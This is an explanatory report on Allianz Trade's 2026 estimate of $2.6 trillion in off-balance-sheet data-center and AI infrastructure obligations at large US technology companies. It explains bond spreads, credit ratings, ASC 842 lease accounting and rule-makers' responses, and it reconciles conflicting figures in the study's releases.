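# Allianz Trade's estimate of $2.6 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations at big US technology companies

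## What Allianz Trade reported, and the terms needed to read it

In September 2026 the credit insurer Allianz Trade published a study of the debts that large US technology companies are taking on to build data centers for artificial intelligence. It reported that the companies' off-balance-sheet obligations had risen within a year from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion. These are payments that a company has contracted to make and discloses in the notes to its accounts, but has not yet recorded as a liability. Most come from leases on data centers that the tenant cannot use yet and from long-term contracts for computing capacity or power. Ordinary long-term debt also grew, rising 86 percent in the 12 months to mid-2026 across Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. Allianz Trade considers default a remote risk and sees a fall in the market value of the companies'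 bonds as the larger danger.

The paper comes from Allianz Research, the economics department of the Allianz group, which includes Allianz Trade. Its four authors, Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer, work at Allianz Investment Management, which invests the money of the group's insurance companies, so they look at technology bonds as potential holders. The group published nearly identical summaries on two of its websites, Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* and Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026). The Allianz Trade version is dated 10 September and ends with an extra line advising investors to weigh this risk when deciding how large a position to hold.

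Two press releases followed on the morning of 11 September, fourteen minutes apart. The first was ACREDIA's *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen … steigen* (2026), or "AI build-out drives up hidden obligations". Acredia is an Austrian credit insurer that presents the study as joint work with Allianz Trade. The second, from Hamburg, was Allianz Trade's *KI-Boom auf Pump*, or "AI boom on credit". The German broadcaster n-tv carried the story on its site that afternoon in *Studie* (2026). The releases put $2.6 trillion in the headline, but Allianz's web summary gives only "more than $1 trillion" for the eight companies. A Dutch account published three days later, Analist.nl's *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, ties the $2.6 trillion to five companies, while ACREDIA ties it to eight.

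A trade-credit insurer protects sellers against customers who do not pay. For example, a furniture maker might deliver $50,000 worth of desks to a chain of shops and give it 60 days to pay. If the chain goes bankrupt on day 40, the insurer covers most of the loss. The insurer therefore has to judge the finances of many companies that are not its clients. Allianz Trade also sells these judgements through its *Economic &amp; Trade Risk Insights*, which offers exporters credit ratings and help in assessing buyers.

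Allianz Trade also forecasts bankruptcies, and AI had entered those forecasts before the September study. Its *Global insolvencies* forecast that business failures worldwide would rise by 6 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, and listed a bursting of the AI boom among the risks that could add to them, especially in the United States and Europe. By February 2026 the insurer was asking whether the wave of investment matched any realistic level of demand. Its *The AI boom* (2026) estimated that AI-related investment had supported more than half of US economic growth in 2025. Few of the insurer's clients are probably much worried that Microsoft will fail to pay an invoice, but many trade with businesses that depend on Microsoft's spending. ACREDIA makes a similar case for Austria, where many firms rely on the big US providers' infrastructure. A credit insurer can also benefit commercially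 when companies worry about other companies' debts, which may partly explain why the press releases and the paper differ in tone.

### Balance sheets, liabilities and notes

A balance sheet lists what a household or company owns and owes on a single day. For example, a family might have a $400,000 house, $20,000 in the bank and a $250,000 mortgage. The mortgage is a liability, which is money the family already owes. Subtracting it from the $420,000 the family owns leaves $170,000. In a company, the remainder belongs to the shareholders, and accountants call it equity.

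Now the family signs a lease on a flat that is still being built. The rent is $2,000 a month for five years, starting the day it gets the keys. The family has promised to pay $120,000, but signing the lease doesn't change its balance sheet, because it doesn't have the flat or owe any rent yet. If the family had to publish accounts as a listed company does, it would describe the lease in a note to the accounts, which is an explanation printed after the balance sheet.

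Most of the data-center leases in the Allianz study are like that flat. The debt is "hidden", as the press releases and many newspapers put it, only in the sense that it is missing from the balance-sheet total. Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, which passes on an earlier count by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, describes the sums as annotated in the companies' quarterly statements, so anyone who reads the notes can find them. Much of this debt moves onto the balance sheet when the data centers start operating (Fortune, 2026). Johan Geeroms, who directs risk underwriting for Allianz Trade in the Benelux countries, told Analist.nl that the contracts are not loose plans and that the companies will eventually have to pay. Much of the capacity they have reserved will arrive only between 2027 and 2031.

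### Bonds, spreads and default insurance

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. Someone who buys a ten-year bond for $1,000 with 5 percent interest receives $50 a year for ten years and then the $1,000 back. The company's payments stay the same, but the price at which the holder could sell the bond can change. The risk that Allianz puts first depends entirely on changes in that price.

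Say that a year of bad news leads investors to demand 6 percent a year from this company. Nobody will now pay $1,000 for a bond that yields 5. The price has to drop until the same payments amount to a 6 percent return, and for a bond with ten years left that price is the present value of the payments:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{50}{1.06^t} + \frac{1000}{1.06^{10}} \approx 926$$

The holder has a paper loss of about 7 percent, even though the company has missed no payment. Longer bonds lose more, so the same one-point rise takes about 4 percent off a five-year bond and 14 percent off a 30-year one. The big cloud companies have been borrowing for long periods. According to the business school IESE, most of their recent bonds run for five years or more, and Meta sold 30- and 40-year bonds in October 2025.

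A company bond's yield has two parts. The first is what a lender could earn on US government bonds (Treasuries), which investors regard as safe. The second is the credit spread, the extra yearly yield for taking the risk that the company fails to pay. Investors measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Meta's 30-year bond came at 98 basis points over Treasuries, according to IESE, so a lender earns an extra $9.80 a year on each $1,000 lent to Meta for 30 years. Allianz Trade's *Credit risk relocated, not removed* (2026) put the spread on US investment-grade bonds at about 75 basis points that July. A bond's spread can widen even when Treasury yields don't change, and the bond's price then falls.

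A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance on a bond. A pension fund that holds $10 million of a company's debt might pay 50 basis points a year, or $50,000, to a bank, which in return covers the fund's loss if the company defaults. Fifty basis points is roughly the average that Allianz reports for its panel of eight. The price carries an implied probability. If lenders typically recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the bank loses 60, and it breaks even at 50 basis points when the chance of default is about 0.8 percent a year. (Sellers want some profit for bearing the risk, so the true chance is probably lower.)

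Prices look very different for a company whose lenders fear default. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI and is not among the eight, had a five-year bond whose price fell 16 percent between July and October 2026 as its yield rose from 10 to 15 percent. CoreWeave's CDS price also implied a probability of default above 60 percent within five years, according to an article that the economist Menzie Chinn quotes in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The fall in the bond's price roughly matches the arithmetic above, since a five-year bond paying 10 percent loses about 17 percent of its price when buyers start asking for 15.

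### Ratings and the investment-grade line

Rating agencies publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The Allianz paper uses Moody's scale, which runs from Aaa down through Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B to the grades for companies in or near default. S&P and Fitch write the equivalent grades as AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and so on. Most grades are divided into three steps, such as Aa1, Aa2 and Aa3, and bond traders call each step a notch.

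The most important dividing line is between Baa and Ba (BBB and BB). Bonds rated Baa or higher are investment grade, and those rated Ba or lower are speculative grade, also called high yield or junk. Many pension funds and insurers have rules that limit or forbid holding speculative-grade bonds, so when a company's rating falls even one step across this line, some of its lenders have to sell its bonds.

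Allianz writes that counting the off-balance-sheet obligations lowers credit quality by "one to two notches", and gives as examples Microsoft, which falls from Aaa to A, and Meta, which falls from Baa to Ba. On Moody's scale, however, even the top of the A range is four notches below Aaa. The examples make sense only if a notch here means a whole letter grade, which would make the claim much stronger than a bond trader would take it to be. The ratings in these examples come from models. No agency had moved Meta to Ba, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that Moody's saw no imminent risk to the investment-grade ratings of the large cloud companies.

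### Why lenders and shareholders stand to gain and lose differently

The study's central argument is that if the AI build-out pays off, shareholders get the profits and lenders get only the interest in their contract. If it fails, lenders share in the loss.

For example, an invented company has an existing business worth $100 billion and borrows $50 billion at no interest to build data centers. If AI succeeds and the data centers are worth $120 billion, the company is worth $220 billion. Lenders get their $50 billion back and shareholders keep $170 billion. If AI disappoints and the data centers are worth only $10 billion, the company is worth $110 billion. Lenders still get $50 billion, and shareholders keep $60 billion. Lenders lose money only if the existing business also shrinks. If it falls to $30 billion and the data centers are worth $10 billion, lenders get the whole $40 billion,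 which is $10 billion less than they are owed. In general, if assets are worth *V* and debt is *D*, lenders receive the smaller of *V* and *D*, and shareholders receive any value above *D*.

Allianz's statement that "credit absorbs the loss if it fails" goes too far, because shareholders absorb the loss first. These companies have a great deal of shareholders' equity. By the study's own reckoning, recognised debt, meaning borrowing already on the balance sheet, is below 7 percent of asset value at all eight. The middle case fits them, at least before counting their leases. Nobody defaults, but the shareholders' equity protecting lenders shrinks from a comfortable level, so the next buyer of the bonds asks for a wider spread and the price falls. Allianz can therefore call default remote and still tell bondholders to worry. Michael Kolb, Acredia's chief executive, made much the same point in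 Acredia's release, saying that bonds lose market value as spreads widen, even while the companies meet their obligations.

Such a bond also has more room to lose value than to gain it. Meta's spread of 98 basis points can narrow by at most 98, at which point lenders would be treating Meta as no riskier than the US government. Spreads can widen without a comparable limit, as CoreWeave's lenders found. Allianz therefore expects spreads to narrow very little even if the AI business is profitable.

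All corporate lending works this way, and lenders accept it for a price. Allianz disputes that the price has kept up with the risk. It puts the compensation at under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year ones. Analist.nl reported these figures as the bonds' return, but Treasuries alone pay more than that, so the figures must be the extra yield over a safe bond. Lenders who bought bonds in 2025 also cannot renegotiate. Meta's spread of 98 basis points is fixed for 30 years, however many leases the company signs in that time.

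The off-balance-sheet obligations matter to the argument because of those leases. According to Analist.nl, Allianz Trade points out that the long-term commitments for data centers, energy and computing power continue even if AI income falls short. The company then has to pay the rent and interest out of less income than it expected. A bondholder who can wait until the bond matures may be unaffected, provided the company pays in full. Pension funds and insurers often cannot simply wait, because many have to report their bonds at market prices and some will need to sell before maturity. That is why Geeroms addressed the warning specifically to Dutch pension funds.

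## Why a signed contract is not yet a debt under US accounting rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules that keep most of Allianz's $2.6 trillion off the balance sheet. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of listed companies, enforces them. Accountants cite the rules by number. For example, ASC 842 is the part of the Accounting Standards Codification that covers leases.

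Under US accounting rules, a signed contract generally becomes a debt only once the other side has delivered. Leases, guarantees and separate legal entities each have their own version of this rule, and the details determine how much of a data center's cost ever appears as a liability.

### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under older rules, a company could rent offices or aircraft for many years and disclose most of those leases only in the notes to its financial statements. FASB ended this with a new standard in 2016. The standard was meant to make companies more transparent and easier to compare by putting leases on the balance sheet, according to FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-11* (2018). A long lease now becomes a liability, but not on the day the company signs it.

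ASC 842 separates the inception of a lease from its commencement. At inception the parties agree on terms, and the agreement "creates enforceable rights and obligations" (Deloitte, *Recognition and Measurement*). The tenant records a liability only at commencement, when the landlord makes the property available for use, regardless of when rent is first due. Deloitte's *Commencement Date, Lease Term, and Purchase Options* gives the example of an office lease signed on 1 January, with rent due from 1 June. The tenant may enter at once to make improvements, so the lease commences in January. Similarly, a cloud company records a liability when it gets access to a data center, even if it then spends six months installing servers. If it rents several buildings under one agreement, each has its own commencement date, so the company records the liability in stages.

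A tenant that controls a building during construction has to record it much earlier, because ASC 842 treats the tenant as the owner from that point. According to RSM's *Insights from the 2025 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025), SEC staff told accountants that the standard's list of signs of control is not exhaustive and that companies have to weigh all the facts.

The liability is smaller than the sum of the rents. KPMG's *ASC 842 for lessees* defines it as the present value of the unpaid lease payments. The tenant discounts them at the interest rate built into the lease or, if it can't readily determine that rate, at the rate it would pay to borrow.

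For example, a company signs a lease in 2026 on a data center that the landlord will hand over at the start of 2028. The rent is $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years. In its accounts for 2026, the company reports $15 billion in the notes and nothing on the balance sheet. When it gets the building, it records a liability, which at 5 percent comes to

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{15} \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{1.05^t} \approx \$10.4\text{ billion}$$

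The remaining $4.6 billion is in effect interest for paying over 15 years. The company also records the right to use the building as an asset about equal to the lease liability, so its equity hardly changes.

Anyone who adds the $15 billion to the company's recorded debt is therefore mixing two measures. The accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky made this objection to a *Wall Street Journal* chart that set $904 billion of future rents beside recorded liabilities. She found that the liability on leases already running is about 20 percent below the remaining rents. The same reduction would cut the $904 billion to about $723 billion. *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes her and argues that even this is probably too high, because many of the new leases run for 15 to 20 years and discounting reduces long leases more. The example supports this,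 since discounting a 15-year lease at 5 percent reduces it by 31 percent.

### Short leases and the guarantees behind them

Now suppose the company rents the same building at the same rent for five years, with options to renew for ten more. Under ASC 842, it counts the optional years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), puts that threshold at a likelihood of more than 70 percent. If the company doesn't meet it, it reports $5 billion in the notes in 2026 and a liability of about $4.3 billion in 2028, even though it may well stay for all 15 years.

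AI companies have a business reason to want such leases. US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but the chips and network equipment inside an AI data center last only four to six. When the equipment wears out or becomes outdated, the tenant has to decide whether to replace it, which can cost far more than the rent. Moody's points out that some of these decisions are many years away, because the tenant will not take over the building for two or three years. By then its plans for AI may have changed. A first term that matches the life of the equipment lets the tenant decide whether to renew the lease at the same time as it decides whether to replace the equipment.

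The landlord, by contrast, has borrowed billions for a specialized building that might stand for decades, and its lenders want to know who will pay after year five. So the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed sum. Meta's leases on its Louisiana campus, for example, have four-year initial terms and a guarantee threshold that starts at about $28 billion.

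In the invented lease, the ten optional years of rent are worth $7.7 billion at the end of year five. If the tenant guarantees that the building will be worth that much then, the landlord has about the same protection as under a 15-year lease. If nobody else wants the building and it is worth nothing, the tenant pays the full $7.7 billion. The first five years of rent and this payment together come to $10.4 billion in 2028 money, the same as the liability on the 15-year lease.

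| Lease at $1 billion a year from 2028 | Rents in the 2026 notes | Liability in 2026 | Liability at commencement | Largest unavoidable cost, in 2028 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $15 billion | None | $10.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 5 years, optional renewals | $5 billion | None | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 5 years, optional renewals, $7.7 billion guarantee | $5 billion | None | $4.3 billion | $10.4 billion |

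The guarantee adds nothing to the liability in the last row because ASC 842 counts only what the tenant will probably owe under such a guarantee. The rules for most other guarantees are stricter. For example, a company that guarantees a supplier's bank loan generally records the fair value of that promise at the start, even if it thinks it will never pay. Under a guarantee inside a lease, the tenant owes money only if the lease ends and the building is worth less than the agreed sum.

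These two thresholds leave a gap. Suppose the company thinks it has a 60 percent chance of renewing. That is too low to count the later rents, and the 40 percent chance of leaving is too low to make a payment under the guarantee probable. The company therefore records neither, even though it has to either stay and pay rent or leave and make up any shortfall. Moody's describes this gap and considers it reasonable for companies to use it, given how uncertain AI is.

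ASC 842 has a partial safeguard. Deloitte explains that a tenant should count the renewal years from the start if the penalty for leaving is large enough that it has little real choice but to stay. The tenant should also consider how specialized the building is, how much it will have spent on improvements, and what moving would cost. A $7.7 billion guarantee looks like a severe penalty next to rent of $1 billion a year, but the tenant owes that much only if the building is worthless. If it expects the building to sell for $7 billion, leaving costs just $0.7 billion, and it can more easily argue that it is free to leave. A company that is optimistic about future demand for data centers therefore has a better case for recording the smaller liability.

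Many leases don't have this problem. According to a summary of press coverage in the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026), many of the big companies' commitments run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle's are especially large. For these leases, as in the first row of the table, the notes overstate the eventual liability. For short leases with guarantees, the notes can understate what the tenant may have to pay. A total that combines both kinds, as Allianz's probably does, contains errors in both directions.

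### When a tenant must count the landlord's borrowing

The landlord is often a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that owns one data center and has borrowed against it. If the vehicle owes $20 billion and the tenant has to consolidate it, the tenant adds the whole $20 billion to its own debt and the building to its assets. Otherwise, the tenant records only its lease.

Under ASC 810, the consolidation standard, a company must consolidate a typical data center vehicle if the company has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and also stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant. According to RSM, even a tenant that owns no shares in the vehicle can have a stake in its results, for instance through a residual value guarantee or renewal options.

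So a tenant with a large guarantee may easily meet the condition about losses, and the outcome then depends on power. SEC staff listed activities that may matter, including design and construction, leasing, operations and maintenance, and finding a new tenant or buyer. Another speaker at the conference reminded companies to judge power over the vehicle's entire life, not just the lease. This probably helps tenants with short leases, because a company that has rented a building for five years can argue that someone else will make the decisions that determine its value over the following 25. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* reports that Meta, for instance, does not consolidate the venture that owns its Louisiana campus.

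### Orders for chips, power and computing capacity

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. ASC 440 requires companies to disclose certain long-term commitments that they can't cancel, but they don't record a liability until delivery. A company that orders $10 billion worth of servers in 2026 for delivery in 2028 records nothing when it places the order. When the servers arrive, it records $10 billion of equipment and owes the supplier $10 billion until it pays the bill.

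Electricity and computing services arrive hour by hour. A company with a 20-year power contract at $100 million a year has promised $2 billion, but its balance sheet normally includes only what it owes for electricity already used, perhaps one month's bill of about $8 million. Contracts for computing capacity work the same way unless they give the customer control over particular machines, in which case ASC 842 treats them as leases.

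Only some of the off-balance-sheet obligations will therefore turn up as debt, contrary to the common claim that all of them eventually will. Leases will appear as debt at the present value of their payments. Servers and chips will appear on the balance sheet as bills until the company pays for them, and will lead to lasting debt only if it borrows to do so. Long service contracts mostly will not appear there, although the company will pay them in full.

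### Whether "hidden debt" is a fair name

The notes are public, and a computer can search them. Calcbench's *Off-Balance Sheet Liabilities* (2025) describes the machine-readable label that companies attach to purchase obligations they have not recorded. Calcbench, a data firm, searched for that label and charted the amounts across the S&P 500.

By the end of 2025, five big cloud companies had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun. In *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, says the companies did not avoid a liability through clever structuring. They "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", he says, "but they will."

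His answer is right about those leases but doesn't cover everything the companies might have to pay. The Moody's report on renewals and guarantees, which Gonzales also co-wrote, describes how a company can leave both out of its liabilities even after the lease begins. A tenant that thinks it probably won't have to pay under its guarantee doesn't have to publish updated estimates of the payment. If data center prices fell by half, the expected payment could rise by billions without investors learning of it from the accounts, which Moody's thinks should include this information.

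Investors can also find it hard to tell when the payments fall due. Until 2021 the SEC required every annual report to include a standard table of the company's contractual obligations by date, but a November 2020 reform ended that requirement. According to MBI Deep Dives, Amazon still publishes its purchase commitments year by year and Microsoft gives a shorter version, while Alphabet and Meta describe theirs in prose. Any total therefore requires some estimates, including the $1.65 trillion in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. The word "hidden" best describes a guarantee whose expected cost the company doesn't have to update.

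The argument for calling a signed contract a debt is that the company has to pay. Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026) reports the view of the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant that big technology companies have much less freedom to cut their spending than investors believe, because they have already signed for so much of it. Some contracts are very firm. Alphabet's energy agreements generally have take-or-pay terms, so it must pay for a minimum amount of power whether it uses the power or not, and it would owe substantial fees for ending the agreements early.

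Other companies also borrow against these promises. Morgan Stanley analysts, whose work is summarized in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, explain that a developer can use a lease from a highly rated cloud company to raise loans and build before the tenant pays anything. Developers therefore already owe debt on many of these projects, and their lenders are counting on the tenant's rent.

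A borrower has already received the money, while a company with a purchase commitment has yet to receive the chips or electricity it will pay for. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *How to Read an AI Headline* that even the Federal Reserve, whose own count exceeded $3 trillion in November 2026, cautioned that its figures were "not directly comparable with on-balance-sheet debt". In *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?*, Marks (2026) rejects the comparison with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using separate entities to hide its debts.

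Axios adds that companies could in theory renegotiate some contracts. A chip maker with a long waiting list might let a customer out of an order because it can sell the chips to someone else. Renegotiating is easiest when demand is strong, but customers then have the least reason to ask. If AI disappointed, many customers would want to cancel at once, and developers who had borrowed against the contracts could hardly afford to agree. The chips and buildings would also be worth less. The two best arguments against calling the obligations debt are that the company gets something in return and that it can renegotiate. Both are therefore weakest in the scenario that worries Allianz.

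Allianz's total includes long leases that the tenant can't cancel, which are close to debt, and orders for next year's servers, which are closer to ordinary planned spending that the company can no longer easily avoid. "Obligations" therefore describes the total better than "debt".

### What the rule-makers did in 2026

On 6 April FASB's chair, Richard Jones, added a research project on data centers and on lending outside the banks. It covers the centers, their financing and the related contracts, according to CFO Dive. Staff will report to the board, which can then decide whether to work on new rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026). FASB's committee of investors discussed data center financing on 28 May, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC’s May 28 Meeting* (2026). The board also started work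 in May on new disclosures about private credit. It limited them to investment companies, according to Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes*, so they would not cover the technology companies that sign the leases.

FASB went furthest on electricity contracts. Data center operators sign power contracts of up to 20 years, and Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026) explains that these often count as derivatives, or contracts whose value depends on a market price. A company has to record a derivative at its current market value and report changes in that value in its profit, unless the contract qualifies for an exemption for goods the buyer will actually take. Many long power contracts are hard to qualify for the exemption because nobody can be sure how much electricity a data center will need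 in 15 years.

On 5 August the board tentatively decided to relax that test. Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 5 Meeting* (2026) reports that a contract would pass if the parties physically deliver at least 70 percent of the agreed electricity. Companies would have to publish some additional information about these contracts every year. This would be useful because, according to CFO Dive, no specific disclosure rule now applies to them. But the change would also let more power contracts stay off the balance sheet.

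The SEC has asked companies for clear disclosure without changing its rules. *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (Iacone, 2026) reports that Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said on 7 May that data center deals were prompting many questions from companies, and that investors benefit when they can see how the parts of a deal fit together. The SEC had also invited comments, until 16 April, on how to remove immaterial information from company reports (EY, 2026).

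Investors may also get the notes less often. An SEC official said in December 2025 that the agency expected to propose half-yearly reports in place of quarterly ones, and by July 2026 Jones was preparing for companies to have that option, according to Cohn (2026), *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*. These obligations can grow a lot in three months. Alphabet's leases not yet commenced rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion between its second and third quarterly reports of 2025. With half-yearly reports, its lenders might not have learned of the increase until early 2026.

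## How Allianz arrived at $2.6 trillion, and what the figure covers

Allianz Research reached $2.6 trillion by adding up the data-center leases that had not yet begun and the long-term contracts for power, computing capacity and supplies in the companies' filings. The total was four and a half times the $573 billion of a year earlier.

That increase is a net figure. Leases drop out of the count when the data centers open, and orders drop out on delivery. For example, a company might start the year with $50 billion of leases not yet commenced, take over buildings that account for $20 billion of that, and sign new leases worth $100 billion. Its total would rise by only $80 billion, to $130 billion. If Allianz counted the same companies and the same kinds of contract in both years, the companies must have signed well over $2 trillion of new contracts in twelve months. The total could also fall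 in a later year because many data centers had opened, even if the companies owed no less.

ACREDIA's release links to the full paper as a PDF. The web summaries and press releases leave out the table behind the total. They don't break the total down by company or contract type, name the filings or their dates, or state whether Allianz Trade discounted payments due many years from now. Some of this can be inferred from other counts of the same filings.

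### The date of the filings, and discounting

Allianz's figure almost certainly includes the quarterly reports that came out from late July onward, because earlier totals were much lower. In July, Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt that total from the companies' filings as $821.4 billion of leases not yet commenced and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. Alphabet's next quarterly report alone raised the total to $2.14 trillion, and Allianz published its higher figure seven weeks later. A count made two months before Allianz's by the same method could have been almost $1 trillion lower.

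Allianz probably did not discount the payments, because its total matches a similar count by Moody's that was probably undiscounted. In September, Moody's found just over $1 trillion of leases and $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments at the five companies, about $2.6 trillion in total, according to a Chinese press report, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* (杨, 2026). Moody's Ratings (2026) did not discount the lease figures in its February report, and it probably followed the same practice in September. If discounting reduced the leases by 20 to 30 percent, the Moody's total would fall by $200 billion to $300 billion and no longer match Allianz's.

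### Five companies or eight

Allianz's own statements disagree about whose obligations the $2.6 trillion includes.

| Source | Companies | Amount | Contracts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACREDIA, 11 September | Eight | $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion | Mainly data centers, power supply and AI infrastructure |
| Analist.nl, 14 September | Five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $573 billion to almost $2.6 trillion | Data-center leases, chips, cloud infrastructure and energy |
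| Allianz, web summary | Eight | More than $1 trillion | Mostly data-center leases and long-term computing or power contracts |

Allianz Trade's German and Austrian releases attribute the off-balance-sheet obligations to eight companies, while the Dutch release attributes them to five. The Dutch release is more specific, because it names those five and then lists all eight for the 86 percent rise in long-term debt. A press officer summarizing the paper could easily have applied the study's panel of eight to every figure, but is less likely to have produced a separate list of five by mistake.

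Moody's count supports the Dutch version, because without guarantees it reaches about $2.6 trillion with the same five companies. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reported a Moody's total of $2.8 trillion, but that includes $137 billion of guarantees, which none of Allianz's statements mentions. Moody's earlier figures for the five companies also fit the growth in Allianz's estimate. They were $662 billion of leases at the end of 2025 and $528 billion of purchase commitments, or $1.19 trillion in total. That is about twice Allianz's starting figure and a little less than half its final one, as one would expect about halfway through a year in which the total doubled twice.

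This doesn't settle how many companies the estimate covers, because counts of larger groups also come close to $2.6 trillion. *off balance sheet on the mind*, from 9fin, a news service for debt investors, gives $2.7 trillion for a group that includes the same five companies plus Nvidia and SpaceX. Analysts differ on which purchase commitments to count, and those differences can easily be as large as the obligations of two more companies. Allianz Trade's figure is only modestly more likely to cover five companies than a larger group.

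Whether the total includes suppliers' orders affects what it means. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $2 billion of memory to build them, a count of eight companies includes both orders, for a total of $12 billion, while a count of five includes only the $10 billion. Nvidia can pay for the memory out of Microsoft's money. Each order is a real commitment for the company that placed it, but adding a supplier's orders to its customers' overstates the cost of the AI build-out.

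The web summary's "more than $1 trillion" is harder to reconcile with the other statements. It is true of $2.6 trillion, but someone who had counted $2.6 trillion would not normally describe it that way. The smaller figure may leave out equipment. The web summary mentions leases, computing and power, while the Dutch statement adds chips and Acredia's chief executive speaks of supply contracts. Leaving out equipment would make a large difference, since Morgan Stanley's analysts, according to Axios, found $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments for chips, memory and networking gear at seven companies, against $1.1 trillion of data-center leases at five. The smaller figure could also be left over from an earlier draft, since the five companies' leases and purchases together came to "more than $1 trillion" at the end of 2025.

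### Whether the obligations add 150 percent to debt

The study's best-known ratio is that off-balance-sheet obligations raise the companies' debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average. To check it, one needs to know how much debt the companies already have on their balance sheets. 9fin puts off-balance-sheet commitments at 77 percent of its group's $3.5 trillion of total obligations. The other 23 percent, about $0.8 trillion, is recognised debt. (The group differs slightly from Allianz's panel, because 9fin does not list Apple.)

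Adding $2.6 trillion to $0.8 trillion of debt raises it by 325 percent, more than twice the 150 percent Allianz reports. Adding only the $1.1 trillion of leases raises it by about 140 percent, which is close to Allianz's figure. An increase of 150 percent on $0.8 trillion is $1.2 trillion, which matches the web summary's "more than $1 trillion". The web summary's total and percentage are therefore consistent with each other but not with the $2.6 trillion.

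The models probably include the leases, perhaps with some computing and power contracts, and leave out most of the purchase commitments. The study's wording also supports this conclusion. In describing a test of its models, Allianz Trade refers to "recognizing leases – equivalent to 150% of debt". When it explains how the obligations will turn into debt, it mentions only leases, which are to move onto the balance sheets on a fixed schedule through 2031.

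This is an inference, and ACREDIA, one of Allianz's partners, contradicts it. ACREDIA writes that the debt burden rises by almost 150 percent when the obligations are counted in full, just below a line giving their total as $2.6 trillion. The release may combine two different counts, or the gap may come from the study's averaging method or its definition of debt.

### An average of ratios and a ratio of totals

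"On average" usually means that the authors worked out a percentage for each company and then averaged the percentages. If company *i* has recognised debt $D_i$ and off-balance-sheet obligations $O_i$, that average over eight companies is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{O_i}{D_i}, \quad\text{whereas the ratio of the totals is}\quad \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} O_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_i}$$

The average gives every company the same weight, while the ratio of the totals weights each company in proportion to its debt. The two results can be far apart, as an example with two invented companies shows.

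| | Recognised debt | Obligations | Increase in debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** large borrower | $90 billion | $270 billion | 300% |
| Small borrower | $10 billion | None | 0% |
| Both together | $100 billion | $270 billion | 270% (average of the two: 150%) |
| **Case 2:** large borrower | $90 billion | $90 billion | 100% |
| Small borrower | $10 billion | $20 billion | 200% |
| Both together | $100 billion | $110 billion | 110% (average of the two: 150%) |

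The average is 150 percent in both cases, but total obligations are almost three times total debt in the first and barely exceed it in the second. So an average of 150 percent could be compatible with a total of $2.6 trillion if the biggest borrowers had also signed by far the most contracts, as in the first case.

9fin's ratios make this unlikely. 9fin reports that off-balance-sheet commitments exceed recognised debt at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and are four to six times as large at some of them. The lowest average that fits this description is 175 percent. That assumes that only two of the six reach those multiples, one at four times and the other at six, that the other four are barely above one, and that Apple and SpaceX have no such commitments. The real average on a full count is probably a good deal higher.

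Debt burdens rise by an average of 150 percent across the eight companies, but the increases vary widely. According to Allianz, the debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruple, an increase of about 300 percent each, so the other six must average only about 100 percent. An investor who holds Meta's bonds therefore faces about twice the average increase, while one who holds a less affected company's bonds may face very little.

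### Definitions of recognised debt

Estimates of the debt already on the balance sheets vary by a factor of three, even for the same five companies in the same months. Leung found about $430 billion, counting only borrowings. Nikkei gave roughly $1.35 trillion, according to *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. The difference is too large to come from rounding or timing, so Nikkei's figure must include liabilities other than loans and bonds, probably including leases already running. In February, Moody's Ratings found that the $662 billion of leases not yet commenced equaled 113 percent of its adjusted measure of debt, which implies about $590 billion of debt.

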